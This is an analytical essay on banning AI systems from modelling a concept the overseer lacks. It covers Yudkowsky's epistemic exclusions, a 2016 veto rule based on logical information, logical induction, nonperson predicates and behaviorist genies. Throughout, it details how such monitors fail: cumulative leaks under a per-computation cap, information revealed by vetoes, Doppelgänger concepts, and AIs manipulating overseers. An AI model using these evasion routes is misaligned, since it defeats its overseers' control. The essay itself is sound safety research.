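# Forbidding an AI system a concept that its overseer cannot represent

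## What it means to forbid a concept that the overseer lacks

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safe require that a system never learn, model or use a particular concept. The concept might be how human minds work, forbidden so that the system cannot manipulate people, or a branch of biology that would help someone build a weapon. Such a ban restricts the knowledge itself, whereas most safety work tries to shape what an AI does with its knowledge. To enforce the ban, an overseer must recognise the concept wherever it appears, whether in a sentence, a calculation or the internal workings of a program. The overseer, which could be a person or a machine, may not understand the concept at all.

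Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) named the general idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. An epistemic exclusion is a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to models too crude to predict that part as well as possible. His leading example was an AI that models human minds only in the crudest way. Yudkowsky added that a system able to examine and rewrite itself should also not want to model the excluded part, or it would remove the limit as soon as it could. He described epistemic exclusions as hypothetical and wrote that nobody had investigated how to build one that would survive the system's own scrutiny.

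### Concepts, overseers and pointers

Here, a concept is a distinction that a system can draw and use, whether or not it has a word for it. A thermostat has a very simple concept, the distinction between too cold and warm enough. The system is the AI that must stay ignorant of the concept, and the overseer is whatever enforces the ban: a person, a program or another AI model. The overseer also needs a pointer, which is anything it can use to identify the banned concept, such as a written definition or a set of examples.

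Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large formulas whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers train the network. They give it an example, such as a passage of text without its last word, measure the error in its guess, and calculate how a small change to each weight would alter that error. These rates of change make up the gradient. A weight update is a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and training consists of an enormous number of these updates. While the network processes an input, it also computes many intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input even when the weights stay fixed. Distinctions that help reduce the error tend to form in the weights and show up in the activations, so the network acquires concepts that nobody wrote in by hand or named.

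A classifier is a program, often a small neural network, that sorts inputs into classes such as "dangerous biology" and "everything else". It learns from examples that people or other programs have labelled. This makes it a convenient way to specify a concept, but it can match the labels without having learned the concept people had in mind. For example, an image classifier can match human judgement on nearly every ordinary photograph and then fail badly when someone overlays a pattern that a person would dismiss as noise. People take the photograph to show solid objects in space, whereas the network has learned some other distinction that gave the same answers on its training images.

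Precision and recall measure how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden items that the classifier flags. Suppose that a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 about the forbidden subject, and that the classifier flags 150 documents, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60 per cent, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. If the developer removes every flagged document, ten forbidden ones remain and sixty harmless ones are lost. A developer can usually raise recall by having the classifier flag anything faintly suspicious, but this lowers precision.

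Errors in the labels, called label noise, do damage twice, because developers normally use labels both to train the classifier and to grade it. An overseer without the concept is in an even worse position, because estimating precision and recall requires someone who can recognise the subject. To estimate precision, that person has to check which of the flagged documents are actually forbidden. To estimate recall, they have to search the 9,850 unflagged documents for forbidden ones that the classifier missed, which takes much longer.

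### Why the overseer may lack the concept

The most obvious case is an overseer weaker than the system. The system may come to draw distinctions that no person can follow, but the overseer may also be weaker because a better one is too expensive. A developer with hundreds of billions of words to screen cannot pay experts to read them, and may instead use a classifier far smaller than the model in training.

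Sometimes people deliberately keep the concept from the overseer. One motive is secrecy, since a reviewer who knows exactly which biological findings are dangerous could leak them. Another is to protect the overseer from manipulation. In iterated amplification, a training method that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed, a person with AI helpers splits a hard question into easier ones, and the system learns to reproduce the team's answers. Some versions show each overseer only a small fragment of the question, on the theory that a fragment is too short to carry a message that could manipulate them.

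The drawback is that an overseer who sees only fragments may never read a whole sentence, let alone understand the person who wrote it. In an online discussion of the method, a critic asked how much such a limited overseer could safely teach a system about natural language, ambiguity and the people it is supposed to help. He expected the resulting AI either to refuse any request that required a good model of the user or to make many more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano did not think the AI would necessarily be much more dangerous than a human assistant, since a good model of the user is only one of many things that affect safety. Both relied on intuition, and Christiano still hoped to see experiments on amplification, among other things.

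An overseer may also lack a concept because nobody has it yet. A censor in 1900 who wanted to suppress the idea of a nuclear chain reaction would have had no word for it, no examples of it and no expert to consult, because physicists had not yet discovered the atomic nucleus. An AI that does original science could put its overseers in the same position.

These situations call for different remedies. If the overseer is weak or cheap to run, a stronger one may exist that could check a sample of its work. If the concept has been withheld for security, someone trusted knows it and could build the pointer in private. If no one has conceived of the concept, nobody can write the definition or choose the examples, so the overseer has to rely on an outward sign that it can recognize without understanding the concept, such as an unexplained regularity in the system's behavior.

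### Where a ban can act

An overseer can intervene earliest in the training data, by removing documents about the forbidden subject before the system sees them. The overseer then only has to recognise text. At the next stage, developers can let the system read the documents but block the resulting weight updates, or steer them into a part of the network that can later be removed. While the network runs, they can also erase or penalise the activations, or internal numbers, that carry the concept. Finally, the overseer can restrict the system's computations by approving or refusing each one before it starts.

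Checking computations requires the overseer to recognise less familiar things than filtering data does. A person with some training can tell whether a document is about virology, but hardly anyone can tell whether a list of several thousand activations is. A computation may also bear on a forbidden subject even if no symbol in it refers to that subject. However, a data filter does nothing about what the system later works out for itself, while a check on computations at least examines the system as it works things out.

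Training a system to refuse questions about a topic is not one of these measures, because the system generally still has the concept and may need it to detect which questions to refuse.

### Entanglement, transfer and the pink elephant

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, debated online how hard it would be to build very capable AI that does what people want. Ngo suggested having AI systems make progress on the safety problem itself. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a system to write AI code and to model human psychology in tremendous detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than engineering on the molecular scale. Ngo asked why that would be so dangerous if the system was only solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky answered that after solving some problems, a powerful mind could easily reach harmful strategies. He thought a workable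 solution was unlikely to exist, but expected the first one, if it did, to consist 98 per cent of "don't think about all these topics that we do not absolutely need". The remaining 2 per cent would be thinking about a dangerous topic without producing a lethal plan within it.

A commenter on the published transcript responded to the 98 per cent figure by explaining why it is hard to make a mind not think about something. The reasons concern entanglement, the transfer of thinking skills, and the need for pointers.

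A forbidden subject is entangled with permitted ones when knowing about the permitted ones reveals something about the forbidden one. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why not just say e is evidence for X if P(X) is not equal to P(X|e)?* quotes a passage that uses "entanglement" for two things whose states correlate because of cause and effect between them. The formula in the thread's title gives a test. If learning e changes the probability of X, then e carries information about X, and a system allowed to know e can begin to infer X.

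The 2021 commenter's list was wider than that, with four kinds of link.

- Causal links run from cause to effect and back again, and also between two effects of one cause. They can even join two unrelated causes of the same effect. If a hospital closes only for floods or for outbreaks of disease, then the news that it has closed, together with a dry weather report, tells you about an outbreak.
- Constitutive links hold between a thing and what it consists of. A computer is usually also a lot of wires, so anyone who thinks about the one has begun to think about the other.
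- Links of purpose join a tool to its use, two tools with the same use, or two aims that the same tool serves. A person who studies how locks keep burglars out is learning something about burglary.
- Logical links hold where two things work alike, so that to understand one is already, to some extent, to understand the other.

Yudkowsky had given an example of the logical kind in the debate itself. He said that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because training on red cars finds patterns that work almost as well for blue. One could perhaps build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but it would still know how to drive them.

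Transfer causes a similar problem less directly. Thinking about a subject partly involves inventing better ways to think, which can then be used on the next subject. The commenter suspected that this might just be an extreme case of logical entanglement, but even a perfect list of forbidden facts would omit these skills, because they are not facts about the forbidden subject. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people, who can design cars even though the human brain has a region for vision and none for car design.

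Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how far this entanglement goes. Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the outside world. He took GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as some evidence that abilities can develop separately, because it could do a fair amount of reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing aims. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a system might prove one hard theorem by combining a vast stock of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He also said that his view of intelligence rules out very little in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. So even his version of the entanglement argument is a claim about what present training methods tend to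 produce. The argument is strongest for a system that learns general methods, and rather weaker for one that relies on memorised patterns.

The commenter's remaining reason was the pointer. Tell someone not to think of pink elephants and the instruction itself has done the damage. To forbid a thought you have to say something about which thought you mean, in a way that holds up across every context and every way of carving up the subject, and without setting off the forbidden thinking as you say it. The requirements pull against each other. A vague pointer misses things. A precise one, handed to the system as a rule, comes close to being a syllabus. (The commenter also sketched some experiments in which one would train an image network so that its activations could not be used to tell two categories apart.)

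Giving the pointer to the overseer alone avoids the syllabus problem, but the overseer still has to extend it to new cases. One participant in the amplification discussion described helping a very awkward friend with dating. The friend carried slips of paper with clever replies and read from them when conversation ran dry. It is easy to tell him to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong with it so that he avoids similar mistakes. An overseer who has a list of forbidden examples but doesn't understand what they have in common has the same difficulty with new cases.

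A pointer to a type of thought also presupposes that the type exists, and in *Deep Deceptiveness* Nate Soares argued that it may not. He suggested that an AI's deceptiveness may come from a fact about the world, that deceiving people would serve its aims, and that the AI can exploit this fact by combining thoughts none of which is deceptive in itself.

### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky offered two small puzzles that show entanglement when the forbidden thing is very ordinary. One is to build an AI that is very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement, which it must neither know nor want to know.

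Deleting every mention of the basement seems like a start. But the basement affects other things, and the AI has to predict those. Suppose that it holds either a workshop or nothing at all, that a workshop raises the electricity bill, and that a workshop also leads to deliveries of timber. The AI may look at electricity meters and at deliveries. Write M for this month's meter reading, D for a delivery next week, and b for what is in the basement, and suppose that the meter tells you about deliveries only by way of the basement. Then

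P(D | M) = Σ P(D | b) × P(b | M),

where the sum runs over the possible contents b. An AI can learn the left-hand side from past records, with no symbol for the basement anywhere in its workings. The right-hand side shows where its accuracy comes from. Now add the noise that the neighbours hear, the sawdust in the bins and the insurance premium. Separate rules for every pair of clues soon become unwieldy, and it is cheaper to keep one internal quantity that rises with the bill and the noise and that predicts timber and sawdust. That quantity is not officially a model of the basement. Yudkowsky's guess was that many naive solutions would end up here, with the AI constructing something that plays the same role as the missing model because accuracy about everything else rewards it.

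An overseer who searches this AI for the word "basement" will find nothing. An overseer who has seen the basement could compare the suspicious internal quantity with what is down there, but one who hasn't can only watch the quantity rise and fall, with no way of knowing what it tracks.

The other puzzle concerns a very good mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is prime, that is, whether it has no divisors except 1 and itself. This puzzle doesn't involve cause and effect. Ordinary arithmetic keeps revealing the answer. For example, an old check called casting out nines relies on the fact that 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 9 divides 333, and 333 is not prime. Suppose the mathematician skips this check whenever the digits 333 appear. If someone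 then asks her to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), she will still write 3 × 111 = 333, which is a factorisation of 333.

One could forbid that multiplication as well, but she could still get 333 by dividing 999 by 3 or multiplying 9 by 37, or meet it in Roman numerals or in the base-16 notation that programmers use. Abolishing the digit check would protect the secret a little better but spoil her work on infinitely many other numbers. Keeping the check with an exception for 333 would require something to recognize 333 in every form before she finishes the sum, and doing so would itself take a good deal of arithmetic. These problems arise even though the overseer fully understands the forbidden fact and could state it briefly.

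Yudkowsky did not conclude that exclusions are hopeless, because hardly anyone with a practical reason for an exclusion needs both things the puzzles require, which are the best possible prediction of everything else and no knowledge of the excluded part. Someone who does not want an AI to model people in too much detail wants to prevent a particular harm, and some level of exclusion will be enough to do that. The AI could predict electricity bills somewhat badly, and it could know that the house uses a lot of power as long as it never infers the make of the table saw.

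This seems right, and it replaces an all-or-nothing demand with a tradeoff between two quantities: how much knowledge of the forbidden subject remains, and how much permitted ability the ban removes. The lost ability is easier to measure, because the overseer understands the permitted tasks and can test the system on them. For the remaining knowledge, somebody has to decide how much is too much and then find out how much there is. An overseer who lacks the concept cannot write that test and has to rely on a substitute, such as a classifier, a set of labelled examples or a rule about which computations may run.

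## Vetoing computations that reveal a forbidden subject

A 2016 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, tried to precisely define a rule about which computations may run. An overseer would examine each computation before an AI ran it and veto any whose result would reveal too much about people, whatever its official purpose. The author eventually rejected the idea and called the post mostly an exercise in finding flaws.

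It is easy to build an AI that cannot manipulate anyone, and the post gives a rock as an example. A program with very little computing power is nearly as safe but nearly as useless, so the author wanted to limit an AI's thinking only on certain subjects. A very capable system could think without limit about medicine while staying ignorant of the people who would judge its work. Withholding data about those people would not be enough, because a system with enough computing power could infer a great deal about them from very little evidence.

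### The set-up and the rule

A person in a closed room reads an AI's plans and approves a plan only if it clearly describes a cure for cancer. The AI might instead find a text that gets the person to approve a worthless plan. The proposal, which has five parts, tries to prevent this by keeping the AI from predicting the person's answers.

- The agent, A, is a fairly simple program that writes the plans.
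- The forbidden computation, H, takes a plan as its input and returns the person's answer. It could be a detailed simulation of the person's brain, or some very expensive method of prediction. The proposal assumes that anything able to model the real person well could also predict H.
- The goal computation, G, describes the task. It might check whether a plan has some chance of being good. If A can predict G well, it can write a good plan.
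- The store, K, is a list of the results of computations that have already run.
- The predictor, P, is the overseer. It gives probabilities for the outputs of computations that it has not run, using whatever is in K.

The author admitted that G hides most of the difficulty of telling an AI what people want. H does something similar for the ban. It is a program that identifies the forbidden subject perfectly, and P has it but lacks the resources to run it.

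A can ask to run any computation X. P works out how much its predictions about H would improve if it learned X's output, x. If they would improve only a little, P lets A have the result and adds "X = x" to K. Otherwise P vetoes X. The proposal said only that the improvement must not be large, but one can write the rule with an explicit cap, c. P approves X only if

S(P(H | K)) − S(P(H | K ∪ {X = x})) ≤ c.

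P(H | K) is the set of probabilities that P assigns to the possible outputs of H given the store K, and K ∪ {X = x} is the store with the new result added. S is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For possible outputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, S is the sum of each pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ), measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer has 1 bit of entropy at even odds, 0.72 bits at 80 to 20, and none once the answer is certain.

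### Information that comes from thinking

H is a program, and a program with a fixed input has only one possible output. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what that output is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, since a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The entropy of H is therefore always zero for such a reasoner, and no computation could reveal anything about H.

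Real reasoners are unsure about the digit because they haven't had time to work it out. Thinking reduces this logical uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed. The forum post *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) uses this idea to define logical information. A computation X is informative about a computation Y to the extent that learning X's output changes a good predictor's probabilities for Y's output. The veto rule applies this definition with H as Y.

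*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a theory misses if it assumes unlimited computing power. AlphaZero learns games by playing against itself, given only the rules, and becomes better than any person. By classical measures it has learned almost nothing, because the rules and a short training program already determined everything it found. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation does create information for an observer with limited computing power. They define a quantity for the amount of structure such an observer can extract from data, and give practical ways to estimate it. This quantity would not serve as a veto, because it measures only the total amount of structure, not what the structure is about.

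### The safety argument

The author's argument for the rule was informal. It works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that A, using K, could model the person well enough to find a manipulative plan.
2. Then A, using K, could predict H well.
3. P predicts at least as well as A does from the same K. This is an assumption.
4. So P, using K, could predict H well, and the entropy of P(H | K) must be low.
5. But P has been vetoing computations in order to keep that entropy high, so A cannot have modelled the person that well.

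The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3, which lets P ignore A's private reasoning and look only at K. Under this assumption, if A can combine harmless results into a prediction of the person, P can do so at least as well, and P's own entropy would have fallen. The argument also assumes that manipulating someone requires predicting them, and that P's vetoes keep the entropy high.

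This approach was attractive because the ban would hold however someone rewrote the forbidden computation. Lists of forbidden programs fail because another program can always do the same job, and lists of forbidden data formats fail in the same way. Inspecting code does not solve the problem in general either, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can always decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. TsviBT hoped that this would matter less in practice, since one may still be able to work out what most programs mostly do.

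Logical information doesn't depend on how a program is written. In TsviBT's example, a physical simulation of a chair and a simple wire-frame model of it may have no code in common, but each is informative about what the other will do if somebody tips the chair over. Similarly, the unlabelled quantity that builds up in an AI forbidden to model a basement would be detectable, because learning its value would change a good predictor's odds on what is in the basement. P would need only the program H and good judgement about how uncertain to be, so it would not have to understand people or recognise them in a computation.

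### The cap and the measure

A cap on each computation can still let P learn all of H over several computations. Suppose H is the answer to a yes-or-no question and P starts with no idea which answer is right, so the entropy of H is 1 bit. Suppose also that the cap is 0.1 bit per computation. One approved result can reduce the entropy to 0.9 bits, which lets P give the right answer a probability of 68 per cent. P then measures the next result against the new, larger K. After five such results the probability can reach 89 per cent, and after ten P can know the answer, although every result was within the cap.

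The obvious repair is to cap the total by comparing each new state of K with its initial state. Step 5 of the safety argument needs some such cap. But a lifetime allowance of 0.1 bit is still enough to raise the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 68 per cent, and once A has used it up, A may not run any computation that would give P more information about the person.

Entropy is also awkward to cap, because it measures how sure P is but not what P is sure of. Suppose P gives "no" a probability of 80 per cent, and a result would make it give "yes" 80 per cent instead. P would learn a lot, but the entropy would be 0.72 bits before and after, so the rule would register no gain. The author listed other possible measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new probabilities with the old ones. It is the sum, over the possible outputs, of new × log₂(new/old), which is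 1.2 bits here.

The author pointed out a related problem with longer answers. Suppose the person answers either "yes" or "no", equally often, and follows a "no" with one of 1,024 equally likely explanations of what was wrong with the plan. The entropy of the whole answer is then 6 bits. If A learns that the answer is no, the entropy rises to 10 bits, because A now expects an explanation but doesn't know which one. A rule that caps falls in entropy would approve this, even though A would know whether the person is going to accept the plan. The divergence is exactly 1 bit in this case, which seems right.

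So a better measure deals with both examples. It cannot deal with errors in the probabilities themselves, which all come from P.

### A predictor that knows too little or too much

The rule works very well in a case where two computations reveal the answer only together. Let B and C be computations that each return 0 or 1, and let H be "yes" when exactly one of them returns 1 (their exclusive or, or XOR). Suppose P can do no better than treat B and C as two fair coins. Learning either one alone leaves H at even odds, so P approves B. But once B is in K, learning C would settle H, so P vetoes C. A fixed list of forbidden programs could not do this, since neither program is dangerous alone.

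TsviBT used the same construction to show how logical information differs from ordinary information. If B and C are hard computations rather than coins, a predictor given B can spend all its time on C instead of dividing it between the two. Its probability for the right value of H might rise from 50 to 80 per cent. B alone would then provide about 0.28 bits, so P would veto it at the outset under a cap of 0.1 bit.

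If P is a little weaker, it may fail to detect that some program is a disguised version of C. It then approves both B and the disguised C, and A has the answer if it detects the connection. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), an essay about reading the thoughts of an artificial mind, explains why such failures would be common. A Doppelgänger of a concept is another concept that serves some of the same functions in a mind without any obvious link to the first. The morning star and the evening star were Doppelgängers until someone realised that they were the same object. Before then, a predictor that blocked computations revealing the morning star would have approved any computation about the evening star.

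The essay says that a search for high logical information might expose a blatant case, such as a mind that keeps one set of thoughts for show and a matching set for use. But a Doppelgänger may cover only part of the original concept, be spread thinly through other skills, or exist only briefly when the mind needs it. The essay also says that punishing a mind for thinking about something will by default lead it to form Doppelgängers, because it will look for the nearest way of understanding the world that the punishment doesn't block. Encryption is another difficulty. Finzi and colleagues describe pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long sequence of digits. Cryptographers conjecture that some of these sequences look random to every efficient observer without the key. If that is right, some data has structure that P will miss, however well P is designed.

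Making P much stronger is no better. A predictor that can compute H has no uncertainty about H left to reduce, so the gain from every computation is zero and P approves everything, including a request to run H. TsviBT observed that the method relies on ignorance to detect connections, so the overseer's ignorance of the forbidden subject, normally a handicap, is useful here.

P therefore has to be good enough to notice every route to H that A could use, but not good enough to reach H itself. It isn't clear that P can meet both conditions. TsviBT raised this problem for the chair. Picking out the chair inside a huge physical simulation may take so much work that it would be easier for a predictor to answer questions about the chair directly. Given more time, such a predictor may go straight from missing the connection between the simulation and the chair to not needing it.

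The balance would also be hard to keep, because K grows with each approved result and P needs time to read it. With more time, P may find that a result it approved long ago, which A has had ever since, is informative about H after all. With more time still, P works out H for itself and stops vetoing anything. TsviBT thought there might be a clever way to process K in advance so that P could read it quickly, but regarded the problem as serious. Either way, P's reports depend on how long it thinks, even if X, H and the person stay the same.

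### Later work on the assumption about the predictor

The 2016 proposal assumed that a good predictor exists. *Logical Induction*, which appeared later that year, is the main attempt to define a good predictor of logical facts. It treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 50 per cent means that traders can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The predictor is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days elapsed.

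*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains intuitively why this is a strong requirement. If the prices kept ignoring a pattern that an efficient method can find, a trader could use it to make money forever, so the prices must eventually reflect it. This is close to the assumption that P does at least as well as A, provided A's methods are efficient. The 2016 paper also proves that logical inductors exist, by constructing one.

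Logical induction falls well short of what a veto needs. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader as long as the losses stay finite, so it may make any finite number of mistakes, and a single wrong approval could be enough to reveal the forbidden subject. Its guarantees hold in the long run or in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute in general how long the run must be. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any level of confidence, and return a day after which the inductor's probability would stay above that level. That program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible. The result covers all statements at once, so a good bound might still exist for some narrow class of questions, but A chooses which computations to propose and has no reason to stay inside such a class. Garrabrant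 and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Paul Christiano approached the same assumption through his work on iterated amplification. *Towards formalizing universality* defines a question-answering system as ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular computation simpler than itself. An overseer with this property would have any knowledge contained in the computation it was examining. Because the overseers in amplification are people, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of them can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He leaves both that question and the right definition of universality open. There are now two more careful statements of what P would have to be, but there is still no P that anyone could use.

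### What a veto gives away

Even a perfect P would leak information, because when P refuses a computation, K stays the same but A learns that the computation is related to H. A veto can also reveal much more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H is a yes-or-no answer at even odds, and that X is a search that succeeds one time in ten if the answer is yes and never if it is no. If the search succeeds, the answer must be yes, and P vetoes X. If it fails, the probability of yes drops only from 50 to about 47 per cent, which is well within a cap of 0.1 bit, and P approves X. An agent that knows the rule can therefore infer from a veto that the answer is yes.

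The leak occurs because P judges X by its actual output. If P instead judged X by the average information gain from its output, it would approve X every time, because that gain is only about 0.05 bits here, and one time in twenty A would learn the answer outright. Judging X by its most informative possible output works better. P then vetoes X whatever the answer is, and A learns only that X bears on H.

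To apply this last version, P has to estimate what it would believe about H if X returned something that it does not return. That situation is impossible, so the question may not have a sensible answer. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a mathematician in 1993, who could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, the strict answer was that everything would follow, including 1 = 2. They saw some reason to expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers as long as it had not yet ruled the possibility out, but could not guarantee that it would.

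A also learns by observing the world. If it watches the screen of a computer running a forbidden computation, it gets the result without asking P. A workable rule would have to apply to observations and computations together. If A started out knowing a lot about people, vetoing its later computations would not remove that knowledge.

### Useful work and cheap harm

P would also veto many computations that A needs. Matrix inversion is routine in scientific computing, so a fast new method for it might help with cancer research, but it might also help to run H. Facts about the world can also be linked to H, because anything people have made or thought about reveals something about people. These are ordinary cases of entanglement, and a generous cap might make them tolerable.

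The author's more fundamental objection was that work useful to people is inherently informative about them. Looking for a good plan means looking for one that the person would approve. Suppose the person approves one plan in a thousand, and A's research turns up a plan with a 90 per cent chance of approval. P's probability of a "yes" for that plan rises from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent, a divergence of about 8.5 bits. (Entropy would also miss this, because it rises when P goes from near certainty of a "no" to less certainty about the answer.) Any measure that detects what A has found will therefore trigger a veto, at least with a cap near those above. One could let A learn how the person responds to some plans and not to others, but A could then search the permitted plans for a manipulative one.

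This objection would apply even if P were perfect. It is harder to avoid than the others because it concerns the task itself.

The safety argument also fails at its first step, the assumption that an agent needs a good model of people to harm or manipulate them. An agent can have a large effect on something it hardly models, since destroying a thing takes much less knowledge than predicting it. As for manipulation, the author thought that simple learning methods, given plenty of data about human behaviour, could find out what sways people without any computation that amounts to a detailed model of a person. An approved computation might also act against the overseer, and a rule that concerns only H does not protect against that.

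Extending the ban so that A must stay ignorant of its own oversight, as well as of the person, would forbid everything if taken literally. Each approved result goes into K, which is part of the oversight, so every result that P could approve gives information about the oversight.

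## Building an AI that does not model minds

The veto relied on H, a program that exactly represented the forbidden subject. Eight years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed a much less demanding test. It would label a computation either "certainly harmless" or "don't know", so its builders would have to understand only some of the harmless cases.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky worried that an AI might create people by accident. An AI that tries to predict the people around it has reason to model them accurately. Astronomers first predicted the planets using cycles and epicycles that hardly resembled the real solar system. Their later models followed a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and were good enough to reveal Neptune through its effect on Uranus. The best model of a human being may likewise be a detailed simulation. If someone asked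 a simulation of Yudkowsky who it was, it would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. He thought such a simulation could well be a person, though perhaps a different one from him. An AI that tested and discarded trillions of hypotheses about human behaviour might then create and kill trillions of people.

Yudkowsky said it would be very convenient if an efficient model used abstractions and never simulated anyone in particular, but that nobody knew this to be true. A part of a model labeled "abstract" still contributes to the computation, and the whole may still be conscious.

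### A test with one safe answer

Yudkowsky called his test a nonperson predicate, a function N that takes a program and returns 0 or 1. It must return 1 for every program that is a person, and may return either value for a program that isn't. A 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, while a 1 means only "don't know".

This is why the test needs no complete theory of personhood. Anyone who knows one thing that every person must have can build a nonperson predicate by checking for its absence. For example, if philosophers became certain that no person can exist without some memory from one moment to the next, a program that keeps nothing between steps would pass as a nonperson. Yudkowsky wrote that half an understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, though he doubted that anyone could stop being confused about only half of it.

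An AI can also use several predicates together, since a program is safe to run if any one of them returns 0. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick, general predicate would return 0 for most of an AI's models, such as those of planets or bridges, and that the AI would need more specialised predicates only when modelling people. But each added predicate can also wrongly return 0, so every one has to be flawless.

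A nonperson predicate can reject too many programs to be useful. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". This rule meets the definition perfectly, but it passes no program that an AI could be built from. A useful predicate has to pass enough programs to make up a capable AI, and some of those will be complicated programs that predict human behaviour fairly well. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he had no predicate beyond trivial ones.

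Approving whole subjects, such as simulations of gravity, doesn't solve this problem, because a large enough system of simulated bodies could in principle act as a computer, and that computer could run a person. The predicate would have to accept only particular programs, or classes of programs with strict limits on their size and starting conditions.

Yudkowsky also expected the pressure to model people accurately to push the AI toward loopholes in any predicate. Suppose a predicate wrongly approves one program in a billion. That error rate would be excellent for programs chosen at random, but the AI searches for the approved program that predicts people best. A simulated person may predict people better than any program the predicate was right to approve, in which case the search would keep finding the rare mistakes.

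Nobody could measure how often this happened, either, because no expert can examine a sample of approved programs and tell which ones are people. The builders would instead need an argument that covers every program the predicate approves.

### Checking a program without creating a person

The most direct way to find out whether a program is a person is to run it and ask, but if it is a person, running it has already created that person. Less direct methods carry some of the same risk, because a program that analyses minds in great detail might itself create a person, perhaps one quite unlike anything in the program it is examining.

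A commenter on the 2008 post came close to this objection. The commenter suggested banning the AI only from simulating a hypothesis that failed the test, so that it could still work out some of the hypothesis's abstract properties, but added that the predicate would have to check this reasoning too.

The same requirement applies to the predicate, because evaluating N(x) for a program x is itself a computation, and somebody has to know that it is harmless before running it. Using N to check that computation only produces another computation to check, without end. People can stop the regress by vouching for the first test themselves. If the test only measures how much memory a program uses, for example, they can be confident that running it does not create a person. But a test simple enough for people to vouch for will probably approve only simple programs, and the AI needs approval for complicated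 ones.

Another commenter asked why the designers couldn't leave this problem to the AI. The reply was that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. How serious this difficulty is depends on how much understanding of consciousness the job requires. An AI might learn to predict which programs a careful philosopher would worry about without containing anything like a philosopher. But its designers would have to be sure of that before they let it start learning, when they would not yet have a predicate to check it with.

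### The behaviorist genie

A nonperson predicate limits how an AI may think about people but not how much it may know about them, so an AI could pass the test at every step and still learn to manipulate its programmers. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, describes a broader restriction. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie may understand materials and machines as well as it can, but it may use only models of minds from an approved list. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology and a time when respectable psychologists avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads.

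The restriction is meant to stop an AI from manipulating its programmers, understanding minds well enough to redesign its own, or accidentally creating people by modeling them in detail. It is also meant to stop the AI from modeling a hostile intelligence on a distant planet in such detail that the intelligence could influence it. According to Arbital, an AI that was excellent with physical technology but poor with minds might still do something important enough to change the world's situation, which a weak AI could not.

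An allow-list seems well suited to an overseer who lacks the forbidden concept, because it blocks even dangerous models of minds that nobody has thought of. It also removes the need to tell good models of minds from bad ones. But the list applies only to models of minds, and the genie remains free to model everything else, so something must still determine whether each new problem involves a mind.

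Arbital gives two broad designs that handle that remaining need differently. The first is an AI with a clean design, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a modelling problem might become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved models. Suppose someone asks it to forecast a city's demand for electricity. Demand jumps during the breaks in a televised football match because viewers put the kettle on. An unrestricted learner would work out something about viewers. This AI would have to notice that people cause the jump and use an approved model instead, perhaps a table of average demand for each hour and each kind of broadcast.

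Its detector must catch every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have only partly affected. Even the instructions for a toaster oven count, because they make more sense to a reader who works out what the writer was trying to say. The first design might also need two nonperson predicates, one to screen every hypothesis the AI could consider and another for every subprogram and change it could make to itself. Both would have to resist loopholes and still approve enough to build the whole AI from. A ban on modelling alien civilisations may be easier. Nobody has seen any aliens, so the ban should do little damage to the AI's knowledge of other things.

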